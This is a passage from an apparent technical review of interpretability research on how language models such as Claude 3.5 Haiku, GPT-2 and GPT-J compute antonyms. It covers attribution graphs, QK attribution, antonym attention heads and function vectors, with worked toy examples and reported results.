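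By the earlier reasoning, this is evidence against the model having memorised the sentence, but not against it having stored a table of antonym pairs, as long as it looks up the pairs by meaning rather than spelling. The swap is also evidence against fully separate systems for each language, because the temperature features came from an English prompt yet worked at the position of "petit" in a French sentence and 小 in a Chinese one.

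The language swap changes the language of the answer while keeping the language of the question the same, which translating the prompt can't do. The researchers replaced the early features that indicate the language of the context and left the words of the prompt alone. The model then gave the opposite of "small" in the new language. In this swap, the new features did not all come from English, since the experiment depends on features specific to each language. The result shows that the choice of language can change independently of the operation and operand. The other two swaps are the evidence that the operation and operand are shared across languages.

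All three experiments used constrained patching. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researcher has to choose the last layer in which to apply the change. Up to that layer, the change can have no indirect effects. After it, the model computes its answer with the altered values. Direct effects on features before the chosen layer are bound to agree with the graph, so they can't test it, and Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

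*Circuit Tracing* keeps attention patterns fixed at their original values in its own interventions. If the antonym experiments did the same in every layer, swapping the antonym features could not have redirected any attention head, so the missing attention link could not have caused the fall in the "say large" features. The swap shows that the antonym features affect the answer, but it doesn't establish how.

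### How strong the interventions were

For the synonym swap, Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activation in the synonym prompt, a strength they call unnatural. The answer changed at about four times the natural activation, and this crossover point was fairly consistent across the three languages.

An invented example shows what such a crossover could mean. Suppose that, with the antonym features suppressed, the logit of "large" is still 4 higher than that of "little". Suppose also that the synonym features reduce this lead by 1 for each multiple of their natural activation. The lead at strength *k* is then

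$$\text{lead}(k) = 4 - k$$

At natural strength (*k* = 1), "large" is still ahead by 3, so the model's answer doesn't change. At *k* = 4 the two words are tied, and at *k* = 6 "little" is ahead by 2. A real model will not respond this linearly, but the example shows that features can push in the right direction and still be too weak at their natural strength to change the answer.

One possible reason is that the group is incomplete. The transcoder doesn't capture everything the MLPs do, and the researchers selected only some of the features it found. The prompt also still contains the word "opposite", so other parts of the model can still supply information about antonyms. Extra strength would then make up for the parts of the operation that the swap didn't change. *Circuit Tracing* similarly discusses the choice of intervention strength together with the variance that its transcoders don't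 explain.

The less favourable possibility is that the features play only a small part in ordinary processing. Setting them to six times their normal activation may put the model into a state that no real text would produce, and its response in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

The results give some reason to favour the first explanation. An arbitrary disturbance might easily stop the model from outputting "big", but it would be unlikely to produce a correct synonym in the right language all three times. The crossover point is also similar in English, French and Chinese, which suggests that the features act on the same mechanism in each.

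The experiment supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a representation of "synonym" that is common to the three languages and can change the operation when amplified. It doesn't show that the selected features are sufficient at natural strength, or that they are the main cause of the answer in normal use. A stricter test would replace the entire activation at the final position with its value from the synonym prompt, without amplifying it. That would include the parts that the transcoder missed, but it wouldn't show which features were responsible.

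The injection strength required can be informative. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the intermediate step in the Dallas example, the replacements that needed larger injections were places that are not US states. The researchers suggest that features for these places fit less naturally into a circuit for state capitals. Similarly, it would be useful to know whether features for other relations, such as "plural of", need stronger or weaker injections than the synonym features in the antonym prompt.

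### Limits of the evidence

The antonym study covers one adjective in three languages, with one alternative operand and one alternative operation. "Small" and "hot" are common gradable adjectives with familiar opposites, so the results may not extend to rare words, or to pairs such as "buy" and "sell". Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as evidence that a mechanism operates in particular examples, and say that their selection is biased towards cases that suit their tools.

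That bias could be considerable, since the researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. On the rest, the method may have failed because error nodes dominated the graph, because the important computation happened in attention, or because the graph was too complicated to interpret. The antonym prompts are among the successes, so we can't infer from them how often the method would yield a similar account of an arbitrary prompt, even one about opposites.

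In a later post with researchers from four other organisations, Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one input. A graph of how the model got from "small" to "big" doesn't directly show how it would find the opposite of any other word. To learn that, researchers have to compare many graphs, and there is no standard way to merge them.

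Grouping features by hand makes the graphs readable, but it loses detail and depends on judgement. The label "antonym features" covers several features that may respond to different things in other texts. Features are also easy to mislabel, as the researchers found when they studied addition. They could test every pair of two-digit numbers, and the tests showed numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every context for "opposite", so similar mistakes would be harder to notice there.

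A graph also shows only active features by default. It leaves out features that matter because another feature has switched them off, unless the researcher already suspects them and adds them. This particularly affects the English prompt, where the quotation-mark features seem to work partly by suppressing other features that would otherwise make "large" less likely.

In broader checks of the method, *Circuit Tracing* reports a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect) between the influence scores for pairs of features and the effects measured when researchers removed features one at a time. When they made the same changes in the substitute and original models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. This makes long paths, such as the one from "small" in the early layers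 to an answer at the end, less trustworthy than short ones.

*Circuit Tracing* says that in their interventions the researchers typically changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a group can influence the answer, but it is a weaker test of the whole graph, which predicts the effect of every feature at every layer.

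There has since been progress on the attention problem. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an extension by the research group OpenMOSS that adds readable attention features to the graphs. For each attention feature, the extension lists the pairs of features that cause it to attend from one position to another. It is available for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, and the announcement uses the Dallas prompt as its example. In principle, the extension could fill in the dotted line in the antonym graphs.

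### Attempts to reproduce the result

Outside researchers can't repeat the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can examine the study's original antonym graphs on the website Neuronpedia (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*) and question how features were labeled or grouped. They need an open model to test the mechanism itself.

The open-source library circuit-tracer makes this possible, but the paper that introduced it doesn't reproduce the antonym example. Hanna and colleagues instead repeated two other experiments on Gemma-2 (2B). In the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. The effect was in the same direction as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though "Sacramento" was much less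 dominant. The intervention also pushed activations well beyond their natural range, so the synonym swap is not the only experiment that needed unnaturally strong interventions.

Their other experiment is closer to the language swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma-2 normally continues the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") in Spanish, with "baloncesto" (basketball). When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value, the model still continued about basketball, but in English. This is evidence that a second model separates language from content. But it is a less demanding test than the swap, because they only suppressed Spanish and did not activate features for another language.

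Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) mentions work on multilingual representations in Gemma-2 (2B) and Llama-3.2 (1B). The library also includes a tutorial that replicates findings from the Haiku study. According to the joint post, several groups have implemented attribution graphs and reproduced many of the original findings, usually on small models and with some parts of the graphs still unexplained.

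*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* is the closest published follow-up to the antonym graphs. It trained its own models and transcoders and used circuit-tracer on prompts that included `The opposite of "men" is "`. It found early features after the quotation mark that indicated the output language, much like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they did not appear consistently in other kinds of prompt. The language path in the antonym graphs may therefore depend partly on the quotation marks, and the model might need to identify the output language another way in a sentence without them.

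## Explaining the attention step that turns "small" into "big"

The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku do not show why any attention head attended to the operand, or how information about smallness became a prediction of "large" as attention moved it. Each link also sums the contributions of all heads, so a single link can reflect many of them. Anthropic's researchers suspected that "opposite heads" invert the meaning of the features they carry, but they could not test this with the graphs.

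On some prompts, the frozen attention patterns hide nearly everything of interest. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph contains a strong direct link from the first "Sally" to the prediction. The link is correct but uninformative because it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word, which was the difficult part. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a method that breaks down attention scores and records which heads carry each link.

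### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention head gives each available position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. To calculate a score, the head multiplies the residual stream at the attending position by one matrix, which gives the query, and the stream at the other position by a second matrix, which gives the key. The score is the dot product of the two:

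$$s = (W_Q\, r_q)\cdot(W_K\, r_k) = r_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

In the antonym prompt, $r_q$ is the stream at the final quotation mark and $r_k$ the stream at "small". The expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each stream when the other is held fixed. If both streams are sums of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs, with one feature from each side:

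$$s = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{remaining terms}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the activations of the query and key features, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. The remaining terms contain constants and whatever the features do not reconstruct. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution.

Suppose, for illustration, that an "opposite" feature has an activation of 2 at the final quotation mark and an "adjective" feature has an activation of 3 at "small". If the head's weights give this pair a strength of 0.8, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 to the score. If all other pairs together add 0.8, the total is 5.6, and removing the "opposite"–"adjective" pair reduces it to 0.8. Because the two activations are multiplied, a researcher can remove the pair's contribution by setting either one to zero.

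The effect on attention also depends on the scores elsewhere. If the other positions together compete like a single position with a score of 3, the weight on "small" is

$$\frac{e^{5.6}}{e^{5.6} + e^{3}} \approx 0.93$$

and removing the pair lowers it to about 0.10. But if the same change lowered every other score by 4.8 as well, the weights would stay exactly as they were. QK attribution explains the scores and not this competition between them, a limitation that Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. To find out why a head did not attend to some other word, a researcher still has to inspect the scores there by hand.

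With 200 active features at each position, the sum also has 40,000 terms, one for each pair of features, and a readable account is possible only if a few of them dominate. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small number of readable dimensions in which queries and keys align, instead of listing individual pairs.

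### Finding the heads that carry a link

A head can attend strongly to "small" without contributing to "large", for instance because it only passes on that the word is an adjective. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) makes the related point that the features that determine attention need not be the ones that matter for a head's output. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a head loading, which is the part of a link between two features that one head is responsible for. For head *h*, a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*, it is

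$$L_h = z_s\, z_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \alpha_h$$

The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ make up the OV circuit, and $\alpha_h$ is the attention weight. The bracket measures how strongly the OV circuit maps the source direction to the target direction. If one head has an attention weight of 0.9 and a bracket of 0.1, and another has an attention weight of 0.4 and a bracket of 0.5, then with the same activations the second head's loading is more than twice as large (0.20 against 0.09), although it attends to the word less than half as much.

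The calculation is impractical for links that span many layers, because information can pass through one head after another. In a model with 32 heads per layer, a path can go through any one head or none at each layer, which gives 33 options per layer and about 39 million combinations over five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse dictionary on the residual stream at every layer and linking only features in adjacent layers, so no link passes through more than one head in succession. However, they lose the cross-layer transcoder's linear treatment of the MLPs, so links through MLPs are more specific to the prompt and may be harder to interpret.

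### What directs the heads in the French prompt

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to `Le contraire de "petit" est "`. A limited set of heads carried the links from "small" to "large". In these heads' attention scores, they found two notable kinds of feature interaction, suggesting that the model mixes at least two mechanisms. They then tested features on each side of these interactions by suppressing them.

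When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to predict "grand". It began to predict "petit" and words they describe as its synonyms, such as "peu" ("little", as in "not much") and "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

The replacement words were words for smallness, which the model should have had no reason to prefer if these heads had been its only source of information about "petit". Evidently the meaning of "petit" still reached the final position by another route, and the model lost the inversion. The difference between the two sides suggests that the invented example above is too simple, because removing either feature completely would have the same effect if only one pair were at work. The "opposite" features may also interact with key features other than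 "adjective", or the researchers may have suppressed only some of the "adjective" features.

This result fills in the dotted line of the original French graph, at least in outline. However, it comes from one prompt in one language, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly the researchers suppressed the features. Other heads can also compensate for the ones being altered. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head starts attending to it.

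A study of GPT-2, an open model from 2019, gives a partial check. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained the 124-million-parameter version further, penalizing attention links until only 0.22% remained active. The model predicted text almost as well as before. On the prompt `The opposite of "large" is "`, five attention heads accounted for 80% of the attribution from "large" features to the logit for "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2.

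In the retrained model, the queries of these heads depended mainly on features for quoted text, and the keys on features for both "large" and "opposite". Draye and colleagues describe this as agreeing with the Anthropic result, but there "opposite" was in the query. The key at "large" can carry "opposite" in the English prompt because "opposite" comes earlier, but the key at 小 in the Chinese prompt can't, because "opposite" comes later. A head that uses "opposite" in the query can work with either word order.

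The GPT-2 case study also has weaknesses. It relies on attribution scores, and the listed examples for one feature in the "opposite" group are all uses of the word "wider". The retraining also reorganised the model. On two other tasks, only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after. The five heads therefore belong to a simplified version of GPT-2 and may not be the core of the original model's circuit.

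### Antonym heads in the weights

Once a head attends to "small", its OV circuit determines what it adds to the final position. Researchers can study this without running a prompt. If $e_s$ is the vector for an input word *s* and $u_t$ the vector that the output layer uses to score word *t*, then

$$M_{ts} = u_t^{\top} W_{OV}\, e_s, \qquad W_{OV} = O_h V_h$$

is the amount by which the head would raise the logit of *t* if it attended fully to *s*, leaving aside normalisation and later layers. In an antonym head, the entry for "small" and "big" should be the highest of all the entries for "small".

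The researcher who searched 13 models for antonym heads used 54 pairs of English opposites (108 words), each word a single token in every model. Raw embeddings did not work well, so the researcher defined $e_s$ as the vector after the first layer's attention and MLP. A head's score was the share of the 108 words for which the correct opposite had the highest value of any word on the list. Random guessing would score less than 1%.

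The 13 models had between 70 million and 3 billion parameters, and about 11 of them appeared to contain antonym heads, based on visual inspection of the matrices. The best head in Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, mapped just over 60% of the words correctly. Larger models generally had higher-scoring heads, but in both the Pythia and GPT-2 families the largest model tested scored lower than the next largest. The researcher suggests that bigger models divide the task among several heads.

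In the two exceptions, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the best heads were what the researcher calls category induction heads. These raise the logits of related words, including the input word. For "north", such a head in Pythia-1b favours "north", "south", "east" and "west". A category head could narrow the answer to size words but couldn't separate "big" from "small". Another head, in Pythia-2.8b, does separate opposites, because it raises the logit of the opposite and lowers that of the input word.

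Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used a stricter version of the test, in which the antonym has to rank among the top few tokens in the model's whole vocabulary. They then checked whether the scores they computed from the heads' weights predict what the heads do when the model runs. For antonyms in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the weight-based scores and the scores from running the model was 0.86 on ordinary prompts and 0.90 when they made each head attend only to the test word. For synonyms, it was 0.69 and 0.79.

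One of their prompts was "This is a document about" followed by the word. It contains no request for an antonym, so certain heads seem to have the mapping from a word to its opposite built into their OV circuits and to apply it whenever they attend to the word. A request can then work by directing attention, as the "opposite" features seem to do in the French prompt. This would also explain why GPT-J rarely produced an antonym when a prompt only named the word, since a suitable head may exist but attend elsewhere.

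A head can score high in the weights and still have little effect on the model's predictions. To test this, the researcher who searched the 13 models replaced the output of each head in turn with its average (mean ablation) and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the second word of each pair in a list with one pair per line ("true false", "hot cold", "tall short"). In the four models with the highest-scoring antonym heads, ablating the top head generally made these predictions considerably worse, and in two of the four it did more damage than ablating any other head.

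That is reasonable evidence that the top heads contribute. But the list used the same words that were used to identify the heads. It also didn't include the name of the relation, so the model also had to infer the pattern. Some of the other heads with large effects may have helped with this inference rather than with antonyms.

### How a linear map can reverse a meaning

For a fixed attention pattern, an OV circuit is a linear map. Adding a fixed vector can't turn every word into its opposite, as the word2vec example showed, but a reflection can. Let *a* be a vector of length 1 and define

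$$R(x) = x - 2(x \cdot a)\,a$$

This reverses the part of *x* that lies along *a* and leaves the rest alone. Suppose that "small" and "big" share a component *c*, perpendicular to *a*, which represents everything they have in common, such as being adjectives of size. They differ only in their position along *a*:

$$x_{\text{small}} = c - ta, \qquad x_{\text{big}} = c + ta$$

Since $x_{\text{small}} \cdot a = -t$, the reflection gives

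$$R(x_{\text{small}}) = c - ta + 2ta = c + ta = x_{\text{big}}$$

The same calculation turns "big" into "small", and applying it twice restores the original word. If one coordinate represents the topic of size and another represents position on the scale, "small" might be (3, −2) and "big" (3, 2). The reflection keeps the first coordinate and changes the sign of the second.

A reflection can be recognised by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the number by which the matrix multiplies it. The reflection has an eigenvalue of −1 along *a* and +1 in every direction perpendicular to it.

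The antonym heads in the 13 models resemble this in one respect. Their largest eigenvalues typically had a negative real part and almost no imaginary part, which means reversal with little rotation. In Pythia-1b, these eigenvalues had magnitudes close to 1. Random heads usually lacked this pattern, as did the category head in Pythia-1b. The researcher hypothesizes that the negative eigenvalues reverse meanings while other eigenvalues preserve the category.

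The reflection is only an illustration, and that study did not measure a single "size" axis *a* or a shared component *c*. A real head can't be a complete reflection, because its OV matrix has a low rank. In the smallest GPT-2, for example, a head passes on at most 64 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream. To handle "hot" and "cold" too, the head would need either an axis that works for both pairs or several axes.

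The researcher tried to isolate the reversing directions and manipulate them, but the results were inconclusive. These directions did seem more likely than random eigenvectors from the same head to have opposite signs in a word and its antonym, but this was an informal impression. A likely reason for the failure is that the heads also have to convert a word from the form in which the model reads it to the form in which it predicts it. If *T* is that conversion, the head computes something more like

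$$W_{OV}\, x \approx T\,R(x)$$

and the eigenvectors of the combined map need not include *a*. Changing one of them would then alter a mixture of reversal and conversion.

Singular vectors may suit this problem better because each singular component of a matrix reads from one direction and writes to another. *Beyond Components* (2025) describes interventions on singular components of OV circuits related to gender, and counts how often a model's prediction switches to the opposite pronoun. The equivalent experiment on an antonym head would test the reversal hypothesis more directly than examining the head's eigenvalues.

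Negative eigenvalues can also be explained by suppression. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) interprets them this way in very small models that complete sentences with the right name. A head that only lowered the logit of "small" would also have negative eigenvalues, even if it did not favour "big". The word matrices for antonym heads are evidence against suppression as the full explanation, because opposites receive the highest values in them.

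Some negative eigenvalues result from how a matrix is constructed. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) examines 9,512 heads in 14 models and proves that, in the symmetric part of a head's QK matrix, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues are negative. This theorem shows why the comparison with random heads was necessary, although it doesn't apply to the OV matrices of antonym heads.

Recent experiments on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, also cast doubt on the idea that each word has a single direction. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave the model five example antonym pairs and a new word, then tried to make it answer for a different word. Copying the entire residual stream at the operand from a prompt with the other word succeeded 80% of the time. Exchanging only one direction per word succeeded at most 6% of the time with either of two standard methods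 for finding the directions. On questions about capital cities, one of these methods succeeded 73% of the time.

So the information was present at the operand, but not along the directions that these methods identified. Zahedi and colleagues link the problem to ambiguity. Their better method for capitals averages over many contexts, and it was worst at recognising words with many senses. Such averages suit "France" better than "flat", for which they count 24 senses. A different method might find a usable direction. The experiments also indicate that later positions have received the information by about layer 21 or 22 of the model's 34, because changing the operand from that point on had no effect.

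### Many heads with several jobs

The evidence suggests that several attention heads together turn "small" into "big", rather than one dedicated "antonym head". In the ordinary GPT-2, it took more than forty heads to account for most of the attribution in the antonym prompt. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into smaller components, reports that components with specialised meanings in the value and output matrices are spread across several heads. A search that scores one head at a time would miss an inversion that several heads perform together.

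Heads that preserve the original word can also compete with those that help to change it. *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) studied prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", which GPT-2 should complete with "bad". Two heads in layer 10 mainly preserved "good", while a circuit of other heads and MLPs combined "good" with the label "Negative" to favour a negative word. Weakening one of the preserving heads, or strengthening a head in the other circuit, made the model more likely to reverse the sentiment. Similarly, in the French result, "petit" and its near-synonyms emerged after the signal for "opposite" was weakened. In GPT-2, however, the MLPs were essential to the change, so antonym heads may be only one component of the mechanism.

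The same head may do quite different things in other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text and concluded that a narrow task rarely reveals a head's overall behaviour. One head that helps measure line length also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776. Similarly, a head that maps 60% of a word list to opposites may mostly do something else.

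Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across antonyms and heads that match words across languages. These are variants of induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to what followed it. If "hot soup" appears in a text and "cold" appears later, a head that matches antonyms could attend from "cold" to "soup". It would use the relation between "hot" and "cold" to choose where to attend, whereas an antonym head uses it to change what it passes on.

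Another head in the same model shows a measured sign reversal, although it involves places and occurs in the QK circuit. Countries and their own cities have somewhat similar representations in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the similarity is −0.47. Each of 185 test sentences named a country and listed four of its cities and one foreign city. In 98% of them, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other cities.

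The search of 13 models used only English words, so it didn't test whether an antonym head would also turn "petit" into "grand". It would be easy to repeat with French or Chinese pairs whose words are single tokens. A stronger test would use input words from one language and output words from another. If a head that maps "small" to "big" also maps "petit" to "big", it probably works on meanings that the two languages share. Success only within English would suggest that the mapping is tied to English words.

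## Extracting "opposite" as a vector

An attention head that maps "small" to "big" is useful only when the task is to produce an opposite. The model therefore needs some signal for the operation, like the "opposite" features in the French prompt. Todd and colleagues looked for such a signal differently in 2023. They recorded the outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate antonyms, added them up, and inserted the sum, called a function vector, into prompts that don't involve opposites. If the model then produces antonyms, the vector has transferred the operation without the word it was applied to.

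### From example pairs to a vector

The procedure starts with 100 prompts. Each contains ten antonym pairs and an eleventh word whose opposite the model has to supply. Every input word follows "Q:" and every opposite follows "A:". The pairs come from a list of 2,398 single-token adjectives, nouns and verbs with their single-token opposites. Where the original data had several opposites for a word, the researchers used GPT-4 to pick one and checked its choice.

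For each attention head, the researchers average its output at the last token of these prompts:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head *j* in layer *ℓ* on prompt *p*, and *P* is the set of prompts. The words differ from prompt to prompt, so most of the information about individual words should cancel out. The remainder is whatever the prompts have in common, which includes the layout and the language as well as the relation.

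The next step is to find the heads that matter, using the control prompts with shuffled answers. The researchers run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replace the output of one head with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer *y* rises. This is the causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}_{\ell j}(\tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

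If the model gives "big" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.14 after the replacement, the effect of that head is 0.04. Todd and colleagues average the effect over 25 shuffled prompts for each task, and then over the set of tasks *T*:

$$\mathrm{AIE}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{|\tilde{P}_t|} \sum_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \mathrm{CIE}_{\ell j}(\tilde{p})$$

For GPT-J they used 18 tasks and kept the ten heads, out of 448, with the highest average effects. The most influential head had an average effect of only about 0.053, so no single head comes close to restoring the task. The ten heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the example pairs.

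The function vector for antonyms is the sum of the average outputs of these heads on antonym prompts, and inserting it is a single addition:

$$v = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar{a}_{\ell j}, \qquad h' = h + v$$

*A* is the set of ten heads, and *h* is GPT-J's residual stream at the last token after layer 9 of 28. Every task uses the same ten heads, so the vectors for antonyms and for capital cities differ only in the averages.

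A head that helps with one task may hinder another, so choosing a single set of heads by averaging across tasks could easily miss some that support antonyms. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) distinguishes heads that raise the logit of the correct answer from "cancellers" that lower it. In Pythia-410M, removing one group of cancellers from a different task lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56, which shows that this group supported antonyms.

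How well the vector works also depends on how the heads are selected and how the vector is built from them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports antonym accuracies between 57% and 82% in Gemma-2-2B, depending on these choices. A low score for one function vector is therefore weak evidence that the model has no usable representation of the operation.

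### The antonym vector in GPT-J

Todd and colleagues first tried a simpler vector, the average of the whole residual stream at layer 12 over many antonym prompts. When they added it to a prompt with a single word and no examples, GPT-J produced the antonym 24.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the function vector. They added the two vectors at different layers, but the function vector also did better on average across six tasks (57.5% against 9.5%).

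They also inserted the antonym vector into ordinary sentences, with the test word in place of *x*:

| Sentence | GPT-J alone | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last row is the most striking because the sentence should end with a synonym, but with the vector, GPT-J wrote that "injure" can be understood as a synonym for "heal". In these sentences, the researchers added the vector again at every token the model generated, so it had more than one chance to take effect.

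These percentages cover only words that GPT-J had already answered correctly after ten examples, so the 48.2% is the share of those words that it also gets right with the vector. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) reports that GPT-J's accuracy after ten examples was 64.5% on a sample of the same pairs, so the percentages probably leave out about a third of the words. Todd and colleagues report that results changed little when they included the words GPT-J had missed.

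### Why a word offset cannot give opposites

The researchers add the same function vector for every word. This looks like word2vec arithmetic, which can't produce antonyms in both directions. If $w$ and $w'$ are the word vectors for "small" and "big", then $w + v = w'$ and $w' + v = w$ together imply $v = 0$. The same argument applies to any relation that leads back to its starting point when repeated. For days of the week, adding a "next day" vector seven times would have to give the original day, so that vector would also have to be zero.

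The function vector escapes because the model doesn't read the answer directly from the sum. The later layers process it first. If *F* stands for everything those layers do, and $h_{\text{small}}$ and $h_{\text{big}}$ are the residual streams for the two prompts, the requirements are

$$F(h_{\text{small}} + v) = \text{big}, \qquad F(h_{\text{big}} + v) = \text{small}$$

These don't imply that *v* is zero, since *F* can treat the two inputs differently. A toy model shows how. Let *x* be −1 for "small" and +1 for "big", let *s* be a separate number that represents a request for the opposite, and let the output be

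$$y = (1 - 2s)\,x$$

With *s* = 0, the model repeats the word. Adding 1 to *s* reverses the sign of *x*, so the same addition turns "small" into "big" and "big" into "small". Adding 1 again gives −3*x*, which is still the opposite, whereas a second word offset would have to restore the original word. This works because *s* multiplies *x*. Attention can do this because the weight a head gives to a word multiplies what the head passes on. The reversal could be something like the reflection described earlier, with the function vector only switching it on.

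Two further results support this account. First, function vectors for "next item" and "previous item" also work on cyclic sequences such as the days of the week. Given "Sunday", GPT-J answered "Sunday" without a vector, "Monday" with the "next item" vector, and "Saturday" with the "previous item" vector. Second, function vectors stop working when researchers insert them in late layers. In Llama 2 70B, the effect dropped sharply after layer 48 of 80. A vector that only moved the prediction from one word to another should work at least as well near the output, so the function vector apparently depends on computation in the middle layers.

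The second result has another possible explanation. Yanaka and Yamamoto point out that a vector added in a late layer can't correct what earlier layers have computed. In their experiments, task vectors, which replace the residual stream instead of adding to it, tended to work better than function vectors in later layers. The failure in late layers is therefore weaker evidence than the proof, which doesn't depend on any experiment.

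### What the vector contains

Passing a vector through the model's output layer, as if it were the final residual stream, gives a score for every token. For the antonym vector in GPT-J, the top five tokens are "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". These words suggest reversal, but most would rarely answer an antonym question. The vector for capital cities instead gives names of capitals, such as "Moscow" and "Bangkok".

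To test whether these words make the vector work, Todd and colleagues constructed a new vector that gave nearly the same probabilities to the top 100 tokens. Its accuracy on antonyms was 4.8%, a tenth of the original's, so the top words are a poor guide to what the vector does. A copy that matched the scores of all 50,000 or so tokens reached 39.6%. This is not very surprising, because matching so many scores leaves little room for a vector of 4,096 numbers to differ from the original.

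When the researchers added the vector to a prompt with "static", the log probabilities of "evolving", "flexible", "polymorph" and "dynamic" rose the most, by about 4, making these words roughly 40 to 55 times as likely. The log probabilities of "counterpart" and "destroy" rose by less than 0.5, and that of "lesser" fell. This also shows that the answer depends on the operand already in the prompt, and that the vector doesn't promote a fixed list of words.

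If function vectors represent operations, it may be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tested this with Last-Antonym, a task that gives a list of words and asks for the opposite of the last one. They built a vector for it from three others:

$$v_{\text{last antonym}} = v_{\text{first antonym}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

The subtraction is meant to remove "first" and leave "antonym" and "last". The next table gives the model's accuracy with this sum, with a function vector made directly from Last-Antonym examples, and with ten examples in the prompt.

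| Model | Ten examples | Direct vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53% | 26% | 17% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 43% | 47% |

These figures include words that the model gets wrong even when given examples. GPT-J does poorly on the task even with examples, but that can't fully explain its poor result. It was also weak at naming the capital of the last country in a list (32% with ten examples), yet the combined vector reached 60% on that task. Finding an antonym seems harder to combine with choosing a word than finding a capital is, at least in the smaller models.

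### When the question changes format

Todd and colleagues tested the vector in 20 other prompt layouts, with labels such as "Input" and "Output" in place of "Q" and "A". When the prompts contained no examples, average accuracy across six tasks was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. In all of these layouts, though, the model had to supply a word. If the vector represents "opposite" in general, multiple-choice questions about opposites should produce much the same vector.

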